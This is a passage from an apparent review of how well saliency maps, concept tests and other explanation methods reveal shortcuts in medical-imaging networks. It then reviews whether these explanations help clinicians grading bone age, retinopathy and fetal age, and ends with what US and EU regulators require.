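| Sound against faulty network, both on tagged X-rays | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sound against faulty network, both on clean X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
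| Faulty network on blurred X-rays, against the ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from these figures that the maps mark a tag the network relies on but mostly fail to mark a blurred background. They also conclude that the maps mark the tag even when the network is sound, so a hospital might reject a good network. They find that the maps of a faulty network don't reveal the fault on clean X-rays.

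The first conclusion is plausible and fits other studies. The other three depend heavily on what SSIM measures.

### Problems with the similarity scores

SSIM compares two pictures one small window at a time and averages the results. The usual formula for a window is

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, σ₁₂ is their covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. If both windows are blank, every term except the constants is zero, so the window scores a perfect 1. If one is blank and the other has a strong pattern, the score is close to 0.

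Suppose a tag fills 2% of an X-ray, the hand fills 50%, and the remaining 48% is empty. The ideal map is blank except for the tag. Here is roughly how three maps would score against it:

| What the map marks | Tag (2%) | Hand (50%) | Empty area (48%) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hand only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.48 |
| The hand and the tag | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The tag only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

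A map that doesn't mark the tag at all scores 0.48, and marking the tag adds only 0.02. The example is idealised, since real maps are seldom perfectly blank, but it shows that a score of 0.46 for sound networks is weak evidence that their integrated-gradients maps marked the tag. The score might only reflect empty areas that were blank in both the real and ideal maps. The team could have ruled this out by measuring the map's brightness at the tag.

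The maps for some sound networks may well have marked the tag, perhaps correctly. A reliance score below 0.1 means that the tag rarely changes the predicted class, but the tag could still slightly raise the output for pre-puberty. Integrated gradients would then correctly give it a positive score. The doctor would need to compare that score with those of the bones, which is hard to do from a picture.

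The low scores for blur have a similar problem. The ideal map marks the whole blurred background. With a black baseline, integrated gradients can't mark pure black pixels, so its maps could hardly match that ideal. The plain gradient doesn't have this limitation but still scored only 0.21, so the baseline can't be the whole explanation. The ideal map may also be wrong. Blurring an evenly dark background changes very little, so the network may have detected the blur mainly where there was detail to blur, such as around the outline of the hand. An accurate map would then mark only a thin strip and score badly.

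The appendix of *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* also has a table with different figures for what appears to be the same blur comparison. It gives 0.49 for integrated gradients and 0.92 for Guided Backprop, compared with 0.19 and 0.13 in the other set. The paper doesn't define the table's labels, so the two sets may measure different things. Still, the claim that maps miss a blurred background is less certain than the claim that they can show a tag.

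### When the X-ray has no tag

The comparison on clean X-rays matters most to the paper's argument because it represents a user who doesn't know about the shortcut. The paper argues that if sound and faulty networks produce similar maps, this user has no way to notice a problem. But for integrated gradients the similarity was 0.35, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. Taken at face value, this means the two networks' maps looked quite different.

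That doesn't mean a user would notice the fault. Two equally sound networks can also produce different maps, as the copies of one retinal network did in the tests by Ayhan and colleagues. To interpret 0.35, we would need the similarity between the maps of two sound networks, which the paper doesn't report. The maps would carry a clear trace of the fault if that similarity were 0.8, but no visible trace if it were also about 0.35. Only Guided Backprop had a high score on clean X-rays (0.75), but the weight-randomisation test showed that its maps tend to look alike whatever a network has learned.

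A simpler reason to expect little warning from a clean X-ray is that, without a tag, the network has to classify the image by something else, probably the bones. The earlier example with three possible explanations assumed that a network that relies on a tag has only a 10% chance of producing a map that highlights the wrist. That is reasonable for a tagged X-ray, but for a clean one the chance might be 80%. A map that highlights the wrist would then lower the probability of the tag explanation only from 25% to 23%, instead of to 4%.

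But a researcher who doesn't know about a shortcut may still have images that contain it. If a hospital puts its tag on most X-rays of small children, a random sample of that hospital's X-rays will include many tags. A researcher who looked at ten maps might see the tag highlighted repeatedly, even without having suspected it. The danger is that the sample lacks the shortcut or that people can't see it. Consistent with this, the team advises researchers who want to confirm that a network relies on a visible signal to map images that contain it, and to compute the map for the class tied to that signal.

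### Would a concept test find the tag?

The team also ran TCAV, which measures how often a small step towards a concept raises the output for a class. A radiologist labelled six regions on hand X-rays: the fingertip joints, the middle finger joints, the knuckles, the radius, the ulna and the wrist. The team used 325 images for each region and trained each linear classifier 100 times. They also created concepts for the tag, the stripes and the blur.

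When the team tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the TCAV scores showed that the faulty networks relied on them. TCAV did not wrongly flag the sound networks, an advantage over the heat maps. It failed to detect the blur even when the team tested for it. Scores for the six clinical regions alone did not differ significantly between sound and faulty networks.

We would expect this last result from the way TCAV works. A network that recognises pre-puberty by a tag must still use the bones to tell the other four classes apart, so its layers still represent the bones. The score also ignores the size of an effect, so it can stay high for "wrist" even if the prediction now depends mostly on the tag. Reporting the average size of each effect might have revealed the difference.

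A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the scores were the same, and the paper doesn't estimate how large a difference its test could have missed. In addition, the concepts were parts of the hand, not signs of maturity such as an open growth plate. So even in a sound network, a high score for "wrist" wouldn't show that it assesses the wrist as a radiologist does.

One possible remedy is a method that finds the concepts itself. The team tried one called ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts. It separated out the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

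They also tested a third kind of explanation, which ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged X-ray, a faulty network's top-ranked images included more tagged ones, so a user who checked one could have noticed the pattern. But a common measure of ranking quality, the share of top images that belong to the right class, was higher for faulty networks. All the tagged training images were in the pre-puberty class, so relying on the tag made the ranking look more consistent.

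### The 200-person study

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge whether a network was fit for use. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team told one group about possible shortcuts and didn't tell the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or only the network's predictions. These are the median ratings:

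| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The team concludes that no explanation led uninformed participants to reject the faulty network, and that only TCAV did so for informed ones. That is correct if rejection means a median below 3. But SmoothGrad did make uninformed participants more hesitant about the faulty network. Without any explanation, they gave both networks a 4. With SmoothGrad, they still gave the sound network a 4 but gave the faulty one a 3, a drop the team marks as statistically significant.

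The medians are too coarse to support much more than this. Informed participants who saw no explanation gave the faulty network a higher median rating than the sound one (4 against 3), which is hard to explain except by chance.

The study's conditions also differed greatly from those in a clinic. The network classified dog breeds, and participants didn't need a medical background. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, while 52 of the 200 had no familiarity with machine learning. A radiologist would know that a hospital tag is irrelevant to bone age, but might also be more easily reassured by a highlighted wrist. We can't tell from the results which of these would matter more.

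### Two replies

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argued in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that maps contain far more information about shortcuts than these results suggest. They replaced the human judge with a second network that classifies each map as coming from a sound or a faulty network. They trained 100 networks of each kind, used the maps of 70 to train the judge, and tested it on the maps of the other 30. The score is the judge's accuracy, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

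The idea comes from information theory. If the judge is as good as it can be, its average error in bits is

error = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of maps. D is 0 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the judges weren't good enough for this equation to hold, so the team reports accuracy instead.

They used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional, and planted a small square, a stripe or noise. These are the results for integrated gradients:

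| Shortcut | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, clean images of unaffected classes | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, clean images of unaffected classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

On the 3D shapes, the judge identified faulty networks almost perfectly from maps that looked normal to the team. So clean images can hold traces of a shortcut, at least for simple pictures.

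This is a weaker reply when the shortcut is unknown. The judge had trained on the maps of 70 networks with the same planted shortcut, so its builders had to know the shortcut in advance. The judge may also have learned to recognise some other side effect of training on altered images. A hospital that receives a single bone-age network has no set of faulty copies to compare it with. For the method to be useful there, someone would have to show that a judge trained on tags and stripes also catches a shortcut that was absent from its training.

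Cardozo and colleagues' criticism of the similarity scores is better supported. They constructed ideal maps that marked exactly the right thing and random maps of pure noise. Compared with the ideal map for a known shortcut, the random maps scored 0.965 and the ideal ones 1.000. On clean images, the similarity between the maps for sound and faulty networks was 0.996 when the maps were random and 0.991 when they were ideal. The measure is of little use if it barely separates noise from a perfect explanation. However, Adebayo's team got almost zero for two random images, so the two teams must have calculated SSIM differently. For example, if the brightness values are tiny compared with the constants in the formula, every window scores close to 1. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable unless researchers report how they scaled the maps.

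The second reply uses medical images. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They added a shortcut (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area) to between 0% and 100% of the training images that showed the disease, and the test images had the same proportion. The more images contained the shortcut, the better the networks appeared to perform, and at 100% they were almost perfect, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given the faulty networks higher scores.

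The team measured what share of the shortcut's pixels were among the top 10% of each map's scores. Pixels outside the shortcut don't count, which avoids the problem with blank areas. The team used only images on which adding the shortcut changed the prediction, so they knew the network had relied on it.

SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP covers patches of the image and records how the output changes to estimate how much each patch contributes. Attri-Net is a network that first produces a map for each disease, then makes its prediction from those maps with a simple formula. SHAP was excellent at finding tags but struggled with the thin bright lines. The gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop, did poorly. Guided Backprop marked the shortcut about as much in a network that had never trained on it as in one that had. The study didn't test integrated gradients.

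Sun's team concludes that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding this kind of fault. That seems right when the shortcut is visible in the X-ray being examined. This conclusion doesn't contradict Adebayo and colleagues about clean X-rays, because the pixel measure can't be applied to an image without the shortcut. But it suggests that they are pessimistic about maps partly because the four methods they chose were gradient-based.

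### Turning, flipping and inverting the X-ray

SHAP may do well here because it changes the image and measures the effect. Researchers can also run this kind of test without drawing a map. The most thorough one for bone age comes from the University of Maryland. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Deep Learning Bone Age Algorithm* (Santomartino, Putman and colleagues, 2024) examined the network from the company 16Bit that won the 2017 RSNA contest.

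They used 1,425 RSNA validation images and 1,202 X-rays from the Digital Hand Atlas, a public collection that the network had not trained on. They rotated and flipped the images, changed the brightness and contrast, swapped black and white, lowered the resolution, and added the letter that radiographers use to mark the left or right hand. They compared the network's error before and after each change. For the Digital Hand Atlas, where they knew the children's real ages, they also counted clinically significant errors, those that would change the diagnosis. A child counts as delayed or advanced if the bone age is more than two standard deviations from the real age.

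Turning the X-rays upside down had one of the largest effects. It raised the average error from 6.9 to 45.2 months, according to AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022), a report on an early version of the study. The average predicted bone age fell from 135 to 98 months, or from about eleven years to eight. Clinically significant errors rose by 30%.

In the final version, 15 of the 21 changes significantly affected the error, according to the trade summary *stress testing deep learning models building resilient radiology models*. Flipping the hand horizontally, changing the contrast and adding an "L" made no significant difference on the RSNA images but raised the error on the Digital Hand Atlas. The conference version had found that adding the letter didn't significantly affect the error.

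A heat map of an upright X-ray doesn't show how the model's estimate would change if the image were inverted or rotated. A map of the altered X-ray might not reveal the error either, because it could still highlight the wrist when the estimate was years off, as it could for the hypothetical brightness network in the previous section.

But an error after such a change doesn't prove that the network uses a shortcut. A network that measures growth plates perfectly could still fail on an upside-down hand if it had never trained on one. A radiologist would turn the image round, and software could do the same. At the conference, a representative of 16Bit asked how relevant these changes were to practice. Santomartino replied that some were extreme, but rotated and overexposed X-rays do occur, and that milder changes had also affected the error and the diagnoses.

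The tests for added letters and brightness tell us more about the network's reasoning than the upside-down images do. A letter in the corner is normal on an X-ray and has nothing to do with maturity, so a sound network should ignore it. The same procedure would work for any tag, and the researcher would learn the effect in months:

1. Collect the tags, letters and film edges that appear in the training images.
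2. Paste each one onto X-rays that don't have it.
3. Record how far the estimate moves, and in which direction.
4. Remove the tags from X-rays that do have them, and measure again.

This method finds only shortcuts that someone thought to list. But listing everything that appears outside the hand is much easier than guessing which item the network uses, and a program can test the whole list overnight.

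Researchers can train a network to cope with such changes. *Iterations on a Classic A Robust Hand Horst* (2024) reports an average error of 5.6 months on validation images that the developers had deliberately altered, and compares this with 6.8 months for the contest winner. However, the developers used the same program to alter these images and the training images. The result therefore shows that a network can learn to ignore changes it has trained on, but it is weaker evidence about changes it hasn't seen, such as a new hospital's tag.

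### Other hospitals and other children

An altered-image test checks for one suspected fault at a time. Testing a network on children from another hospital can also catch shortcuts nobody suspected, because a tag or scanner that predicted age in the training data usually won't predict it the same way there.

Beheshtian, Putman and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizability and Bias in a Deep Learning Pediatric Bone Age Prediction Model*, ran this test on the 2017 winner, which was trained on 12,611 X-rays from two US hospitals. Its average error on the Digital Hand Atlas was just under seven months, about the same as on the RSNA validation images. This is good evidence that the model doesn't rely on a shortcut tied to those two hospitals, and better evidence than a heat map could give. The model could still rely on a shortcut that the collections share, such as children of a certain age holding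 their hands in a certain way.

An average error of seven months can hide serious errors, so it is a poor guide to the diagnosis. On the Digital Hand Atlas, 194 of the 1,202 estimates (16%) would have led to a clinically significant error. This figure needs a human comparison, because two radiologists would also disagree about whether some children are normal or delayed.

Beheshtian and colleagues also compared groups of patients and found that the error differed by sex, age and stage of puberty. Heat maps couldn't have revealed this because they show only where the network responds. The maps for a girl and a boy might both highlight the right growth plates while the network systematically misjudged bone age for one sex. Detecting whether errors are more frequent in one group, or lean in one direction, requires comparing the network's estimates with reference readings.

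Comparisons between groups depend on the accuracy of those readings. *Validation of a deep learning algorithm for bone age estimation among patients* (Serpa, Elias Neto and colleagues, 2023) compared the contest's third-placed model with an experienced radiologist in São Paulo, by sex, race and age. The radiologist used the Greulich-Pyle atlas, whose standards come from mostly well-off white children in Cleveland. If the atlas is wrong for some group of Brazilian children, the radiologist and a network trained on atlas readings will both be wrong in the same way, and the comparison will show close agreement. To detect this error, researchers would need to compare bone ages with something independent of the atlas, such as how much the children later grow.

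### General-purpose models

Since 2025, researchers have also tested vision-language models, which can read an X-ray without special training in bone age. The companies that run the best-known ones don't give outside users access to gradients or activations, so those users can't apply integrated gradients or TCAV. They can still change the image and compare the answers, or measure accuracy on different groups.

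*Atlas-Assisted Bone Age Estimation from Hand–Wrist Radiographs Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025; published in *Diagnostics* in 2026) tested four models on X-rays of 245 children. Each model received the X-ray, the child's sex and a digital atlas, and was told to give only a number. A radiologist's readings were the reference. The last column below gives the range that should contain about 95% of the differences between the model's estimates and the radiologist's readings. For ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, this range was calculated from the reported bias and standard deviation.

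| Model | Average error (years) | Bias (years) | 95% range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 1.46 | −0.59 | −4.2 to +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.24 | +0.78 | −4.5 to +6.1 |
| Grok-3 | 3.14 | +0.41 | −7.4 to +8.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.29 | +2.40 | −6.9 to +11.7 |

The children's bone ages averaged 10.1 years, with a standard deviation of 4.2. Answering "10 years" for every child without looking at the X-ray would have given an average error of roughly 3.4 years. Grok-3 barely improved on that, and Claude 4 Sonnet did worse. Grok-3's small bias is misleading on its own, because its large overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out.

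*Atlas-Assisted Bone Age Estimation from Hand–Wrist Radiographs Using Multimodal Large Language Models* calls ChatGPT-5 clinically useful because its error was below 1.5 years. That threshold is far too generous. Two radiologists who read 30 of the X-rays differed by 0.43 years on average, and specialised networks usually err by about half a year or less. The preprint's conclusion is more cautious, saying that none of the models had matched experienced radiologists or specialised networks. The models date from September 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so their results don't show what current models can do.

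The researchers partly credit the atlas for ChatGPT-5's result, because the best model in an earlier study without an atlas had an error of 2.37 years. That model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its error with the atlas was still 2.24 years. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different children, but it suggests that the atlas helped Gemini very little. The researchers could have tested their explanation by running each model on the same X-rays with the atlas, without it, and with the pages for the wrong sex, to see whether the model used the atlas at all.

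A single radiologist's readings are also a fairly weak reference. Tanrısever, Yılmaz and colleagues (2026) used a stronger one in *Classification Performance of General-Purpose Multimodal Large Language Models Across Orthodontic Radiographic Tasks*, which tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on X-rays that included the hands and wrists of 250 people. Two experienced orthodontists set the reference classifications and settled disagreements by consensus.

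## Do explanations help the clinicians who see them?

Explanations add little to what clinicians gain from seeing a model's prediction. In three studies that tested the two separately, the prediction accounted for about 85% of the improvement in clinicians' answers, and the heat map or other explanation accounted for the rest. Explanations saved time in one study, but in another they led doctors to diagnose disease in healthy eyes. None of the three showed that explanations help clinicians recognise a wrong prediction.

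### Checking a model and deciding about a patient

Developers use heat maps to find faults in a model, such as reliance on a hospital tag, and have time to look at hundreds of maps, alter the X-rays and retrain the network. A doctor has a single map and perhaps two minutes to judge whether the model's answer is right for one child.

A heat map can help a developer even when it is useless to a doctor. A developer who looks at a hundred maps may notice a shortcut that affects only a few X-rays. A doctor sees one patient's map, which can look normal even when the network has misjudged that child's bone age.

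*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes two further roles for physicians: assessing a tool before a hospital adopts it, and telling the supplier when the tool seems to respond to the wrong features. Both roles are closer to the developer's task. Participants in the 200-person study of planted shortcuts also had a task closer to the developer's, judging whether a network was fit for use.

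To test whether explanations help clinicians with a patient, researchers need at least three conditions: no help, the prediction alone, and the prediction with an explanation. Without the second condition, they can't tell whether the prediction or the explanation helped.

### Integrated-gradients maps for retinal grading

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) tested all three conditions with ten ophthalmologists and 1,796 retinal photographs. The prediction was a bar chart of the model's score for each of the five grades. In the third condition, readers also saw an integrated-gradients heat map. The team compared the readers' answers with reference grades that specialists had agreed on.

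The first two rows of the table give the results for moderate or worse retinopathy. The last two rows apply those results to a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have it.

| | Unaided | Prediction | Prediction and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Specificity | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| Missed cases | 41 | 25 | 23 |
| False alarms | 27 | 31 | 36 |

The prediction helped readers find 16 more of the 200 cases and caused 4 more false alarms. Adding the map helped them find about 2 more cases and caused 5 more false alarms. The confidence intervals for the two assisted conditions overlap, so the map's small effects may be due to chance.

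The maps led readers to over-grade healthy eyes. Readers who saw the prediction and the map were more accurate on eyes with retinopathy (P < 0.001) but less accurate on eyes without it (P = 0.006). Any error on a healthy eye is an over-grade, because healthy is the lowest grade. The specificity figures understate this problem, because a healthy eye graded as mild still counts as correct.

A likely reason is that a heat map can highlight something in any photograph, even one without lesions, and a reader looking for tiny red dots may mistake a highlighted speck for one. Van Craenendonck and colleagues report that the effect faded as readers learned to use the maps.

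*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier version of the study, with nine readers and 1,804 photographs. On eyes with retinopathy, readers gave the exact grade for 47.5% unaided, 56.9% with the model's prediction, and 61.5% with both the prediction and the map. The model alone was exactly right for 57.5%. Assistance helped at every level of disease, including severe and proliferative retinopathy.

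Ophthalmology Times' *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019) reports that about 70% of the photographs in the final study showed no retinopathy. With that mix, a two-point fall on healthy eyes would cancel the map's 4.6-point gain. This fits Sayres and colleagues' conclusion that the map added nothing to the prediction in most cases.

Taly and colleagues found that maps did help when the model was unsure about an eye with disease, when the photograph was poor, and when a proliferative case had signs that readers often missed, such as laser scars. It is plausible that maps would help in these situations, but if the team found them by searching through the results, a new study would have to confirm the benefit.

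The benefit also depended on the reader's specialty. General ophthalmologists were less accurate than the model unaided and matched it with help. Retina specialists matched the model unaided and surpassed it with help.

Readers became more confident but slower with each level of assistance. Nale (2018) reports that assistance added 10 to 30 seconds per image in the nine-reader version. Reading time fell during the final experiment in all three conditions, most sharply with maps. The added confidence is of doubtful benefit because the maps made readers less accurate on healthy eyes, which are most of the eyes seen in a screening programme.

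One response is to show a map only when the model predicts retinopathy, as the system in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* does. That system clusters the pixels highlighted by integrated gradients and draws a circle around each cluster. Readers see no map for most healthy eyes, but a false alarm still puts circles on a healthy eye, which may make the mistake more convincing. When the model misses a case, readers see no circles to direct them to the lesions.

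### Boxes around early retinopathy

Djoumessi and colleagues tested whether doctors benefit from boxes that mark where their sparse BagNet found the most evidence of disease. Each photograph had up to 12 boxes. Six ophthalmologists decided whether eyes had any retinopathy. In each condition they saw 60 photographs, split equally among healthy, mild and moderate cases. The team chose the photographs so that the model was wrong about a quarter of them.

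| Photographs | Unaided | Prediction | Prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Healthy | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Moderate (calculated from the other rows) | 78% | 82% | 81% |
| Time per image | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Readers gained 17.5 points overall, 14.7 of them from the prediction alone. Djoumessi's team emphasises the mild cases, where readers did significantly better than unaided only when they had the boxes. That doesn't show that the boxes helped, because the difference between 61.7% with the prediction alone and 73.3% with the boxes added could be due to chance with so few readings (P = 0.13). Still, this kind of box should help most in early disease, and a larger study could settle the question.

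The boxes made readers faster, whereas the integrated-gradients maps had made them slower, which may be because the tasks differed. One lesion is enough to decide that an eye has retinopathy, and the boxes give the reader at most 12 places to look, but choosing among five grades requires searching the whole retina. Practice may also have made readers faster with the boxes, because the article lists that condition last and doesn't mention that the team varied the order.

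The readers' confidence didn't change significantly. Three of the six had co-written the study and had marked the lesions that the team used to check the boxes, so they may have trusted the boxes more than other ophthalmologists would.

### Bone-age readings with a prediction alone

A randomised trial led by David Eng of Stanford University tested the use of a model's bone-age estimates by 93 radiologists at six centres. They read 792 X-rays with the model's estimate and 739 without it. According to the trial's registration, Stanford University's *Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-based Algorithm for Skeletal Age Assessment*, the radiologists saw the model's output during their normal work and made the final decision. Neither the registration nor Ridley (2021), *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs*, mentions a heat map, so the trial is evidence about the effect of showing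 radiologists predictions, not explanations.

The radiologists' average difference from a panel of four experts fell from 5.95 months to 5.36, about 18 days. The share of readings off by more than a year fell from 13% to 9.3%, and the share off by more than two years fell from 1.8% to 0.5%. Median reading time fell from 142 to 102 seconds. David Rubin, who wrote an editorial on the trial, thought the improvement was too small to matter clinically. That seems right for the average, but the drop in large errors is a better argument for the software, because an error of more than a year can change whether a child counts as delayed.

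At one centre, radiologists read the X-rays less accurately when they saw the model's estimate. They were better than the radiologists at other centres, but they more often changed an accurate estimate for the worse. An explanation might have persuaded them to leave accurate estimates alone, or given them more reasons to change them. The study could have tested this with a third group that saw the estimate with a heat map.

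*Artificial intelligence algorithm improves radiologists' bone age assessment accuracy* (Chang, Chou and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger benefit from predictions alone. Six radiologists in Taiwan read 200 X-rays with and without the model's estimates. With the estimates, their average error fell from 0.74 years to 0.46, and the share of readings off by more than a year fell from 24% to 8.4%. The model's own average error was 0.26 years, so the radiologists would have been more accurate, on average, if they had accepted every estimate. That comparison somewhat favours the model, because the two experts who set the reference ages had apparently also labelled the hospital's training images.

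Junior radiologists rejected fewer of the computer's estimates, and Chang and colleagues conclude from this that less experienced radiologists were prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily. But the junior who rejected the fewest improved the most, from an error of 0.79 years to 0.30, and became the most accurate of the six radiologists. Assistance worsened a reading by a year or more only once for each junior, compared with 12 times for one mid-level radiologist. Accepting good estimates isn't bias, so the team would have to show that juniors also accepted estimates that were clearly wrong.

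### How much clinicians differ

People can respond to explanations in opposite ways, and an average can hide this. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one junior obstetric doctor to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. The participants judged 65 images unaided, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of training images from fetuses of known age.

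The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when participants saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation. The further drop from 15.7 to 14.3 was not significant (P = 0.6). With explanations, six participants became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days.

One participant, who had often ignored the model, began to agree with it on almost every image, and their error fell by 7.1 days. They said that seeing where the model was looking had increased their trust. Another had agreed with the model 97% of the time but lost interest in its estimates after seeing the explanations. Their agreement fell to 69% and their error grew by 4.4 days. The model's average error was 9.4 days, far below the participants', so an explanation that made someone rely less on the model was likely to increase their error.

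Some of these differences are probably noise. Two participants stayed within the model's two-week range on every image in both assisted stages, and their errors still changed by −1.1 and +0.4 days, so changes of about a day mean little. Everyone also completed the stages in the same order, and no group repeated the second stage without explanations. Some participants would probably have changed their approach anyway.

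Age and experience didn't predict who would benefit from the explanations, but participants who later rated them as helpful tended to be those who had improved (r = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error). Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that participants knew when explanations were helping them. The evidence is weak because there were only ten participants, and the one whose error grew most said it was interesting to see how the model had reached its answer.

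Explanations made participants slightly more confident but didn't significantly change their trust in the model. Their average willingness to use such software in their own practice fell from 4.3 out of 5 at the start of the study to 3.5 at the end. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so the participants were not experts at judging age by eye. None had used heat maps for image analysis before. Radiologists who see familiar signs highlighted on a familiar kind of X-ray might respond differently.

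### Recognising a wrong prediction

An explanation can improve average accuracy without improving anyone's judgement, simply by persuading readers to follow the model more often. For a yes-or-no diagnosis,

reader's accuracy = p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

where p is the model's accuracy and f is the share of cases in which the reader gives the model's answer, assuming that f is the same whether the model is right or wrong. If the model is right 75% of the time, raising f from 80% to 90% raises the reader's accuracy from 65% to 70%. On the cases the model gets wrong, the reader's accuracy falls from 20% to 10%.

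Researchers therefore need to look separately at the cases where the model was wrong, as Djoumessi and colleagues did. Readers were significantly more accurate with the BagNet's boxes than with the prediction alone when the model was right, but the boxes made no detectable difference when it was wrong (P = 0.95). The team concludes that the model's errors did no harm, but each condition included only 15 wrongly classified photographs, or 90 readings, so the study could easily have missed a ten-percentage-point fall in accuracy.

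The boxes may not have helped readers much in spotting the model's errors, because they were seldom in obviously wrong places. The team showed two clinicians 30 photographs that the model had confidently classified as diseased, contrary to their labels. The boxes typically contained microaneurysms, exudates or similar abnormalities, which the team considered too few or too mild for a diagnosis. But microaneurysms alone count as mild retinopathy, so some of the labels may have been wrong.

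For estimates such as bone age, a prediction is rarely just right or wrong. Nicolson and colleagues instead ask whether the model was closer to the truth than the clinician's own first estimate:

relied on the model: |second estimate − model| < |first estimate − model|

reliance was justified: |model − truth| < |first estimate − truth|

Over-reliance means moving towards the model's estimate when it was less accurate, and under-reliance means failing to move towards it when it was more accurate. Ridley shows two X-rays from the control group of the Stanford trial that illustrate the measure. The radiologists hadn't seen the model's estimates, so the last two columns describe what would have counted as over- or under-reliance if they had. Ages are in months.

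| Child | Radiologist | Model | Expert panel | Moves towards the model | Doesn't move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girl | 69 | 46 | 41 | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| Boy | 105 | 126 | 100.5 | Over-reliance | Appropriate |

A useful explanation would change the radiologist's assessment in the girl's case but not in the boy's. A map that highlighted the wrist and growth plates in both cases would not help.

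The measure is flawed because radiologists can improve an estimate by moving it towards a less accurate one from the model. For example, a radiologist who first estimates 96 months, then changes to 100 after seeing the model's prediction of 110, is counted as over-relying on the model even if the true age is 100.

In the ultrasound study, participants relied on the model appropriately in 65.8% of cases when they saw only its estimate and 69.2% when they also saw explanations, which is not a significant difference. The explanations did little to stop these clinicians from ignoring a model that was better than they were. With explanations, this under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

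Explanations of wrong predictions can also make clinicians' treatment decisions worse, as they did in a study of antidepressant selection cited by Nicolson and colleagues.

The most encouraging example of readers correcting a model involved a bar chart of the model's scores rather than a heat map. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) describes an eye with moderate retinopathy for which the model scored "no disease" highest. Two of three unaided doctors also missed the disease. All three doctors who saw the scores graded the eye correctly, perhaps because the chart also showed some evidence for moderate retinopathy and prompted them to look again. This is one selected photograph, but it suggests that showing how unsure a model is could help doctors catch errors that a heat map of the same prediction might not reveal. A larger test could compare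 the full bar chart with the top grade alone on photographs that the model had misgraded.

### What regulators require

US and EU rules don't require diagnostic software to display a heat map. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* says that regulators emphasise transparency in defined circumstances but don't necessarily require a particular explanation method or full disclosure of how a model works.

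In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. But the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so adding an explanation to a bone-age or retinopathy model doesn't exempt it from device regulation. In 2024, the Food and Drug Administration and the Canadian and British regulators issued non-binding guiding principles on transparency, which recommend telling users about a device's purpose, development and performance, and about its logic when that information is available.

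The EU's AI Act is more explicit about interpretation. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, must enable the people overseeing those systems to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the "interpretation tools and methods available". Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output.

These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

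Nicolson and colleagues object that the Act assumes explanations will improve human oversight, when some of their participants did worse with explanations than without them. They suggest that regulators should also assess how explanations affect the clinicians who use them. For a retinopathy model, such an assessment would have to include images of healthy eyes and cases where the model's prediction is wrong.
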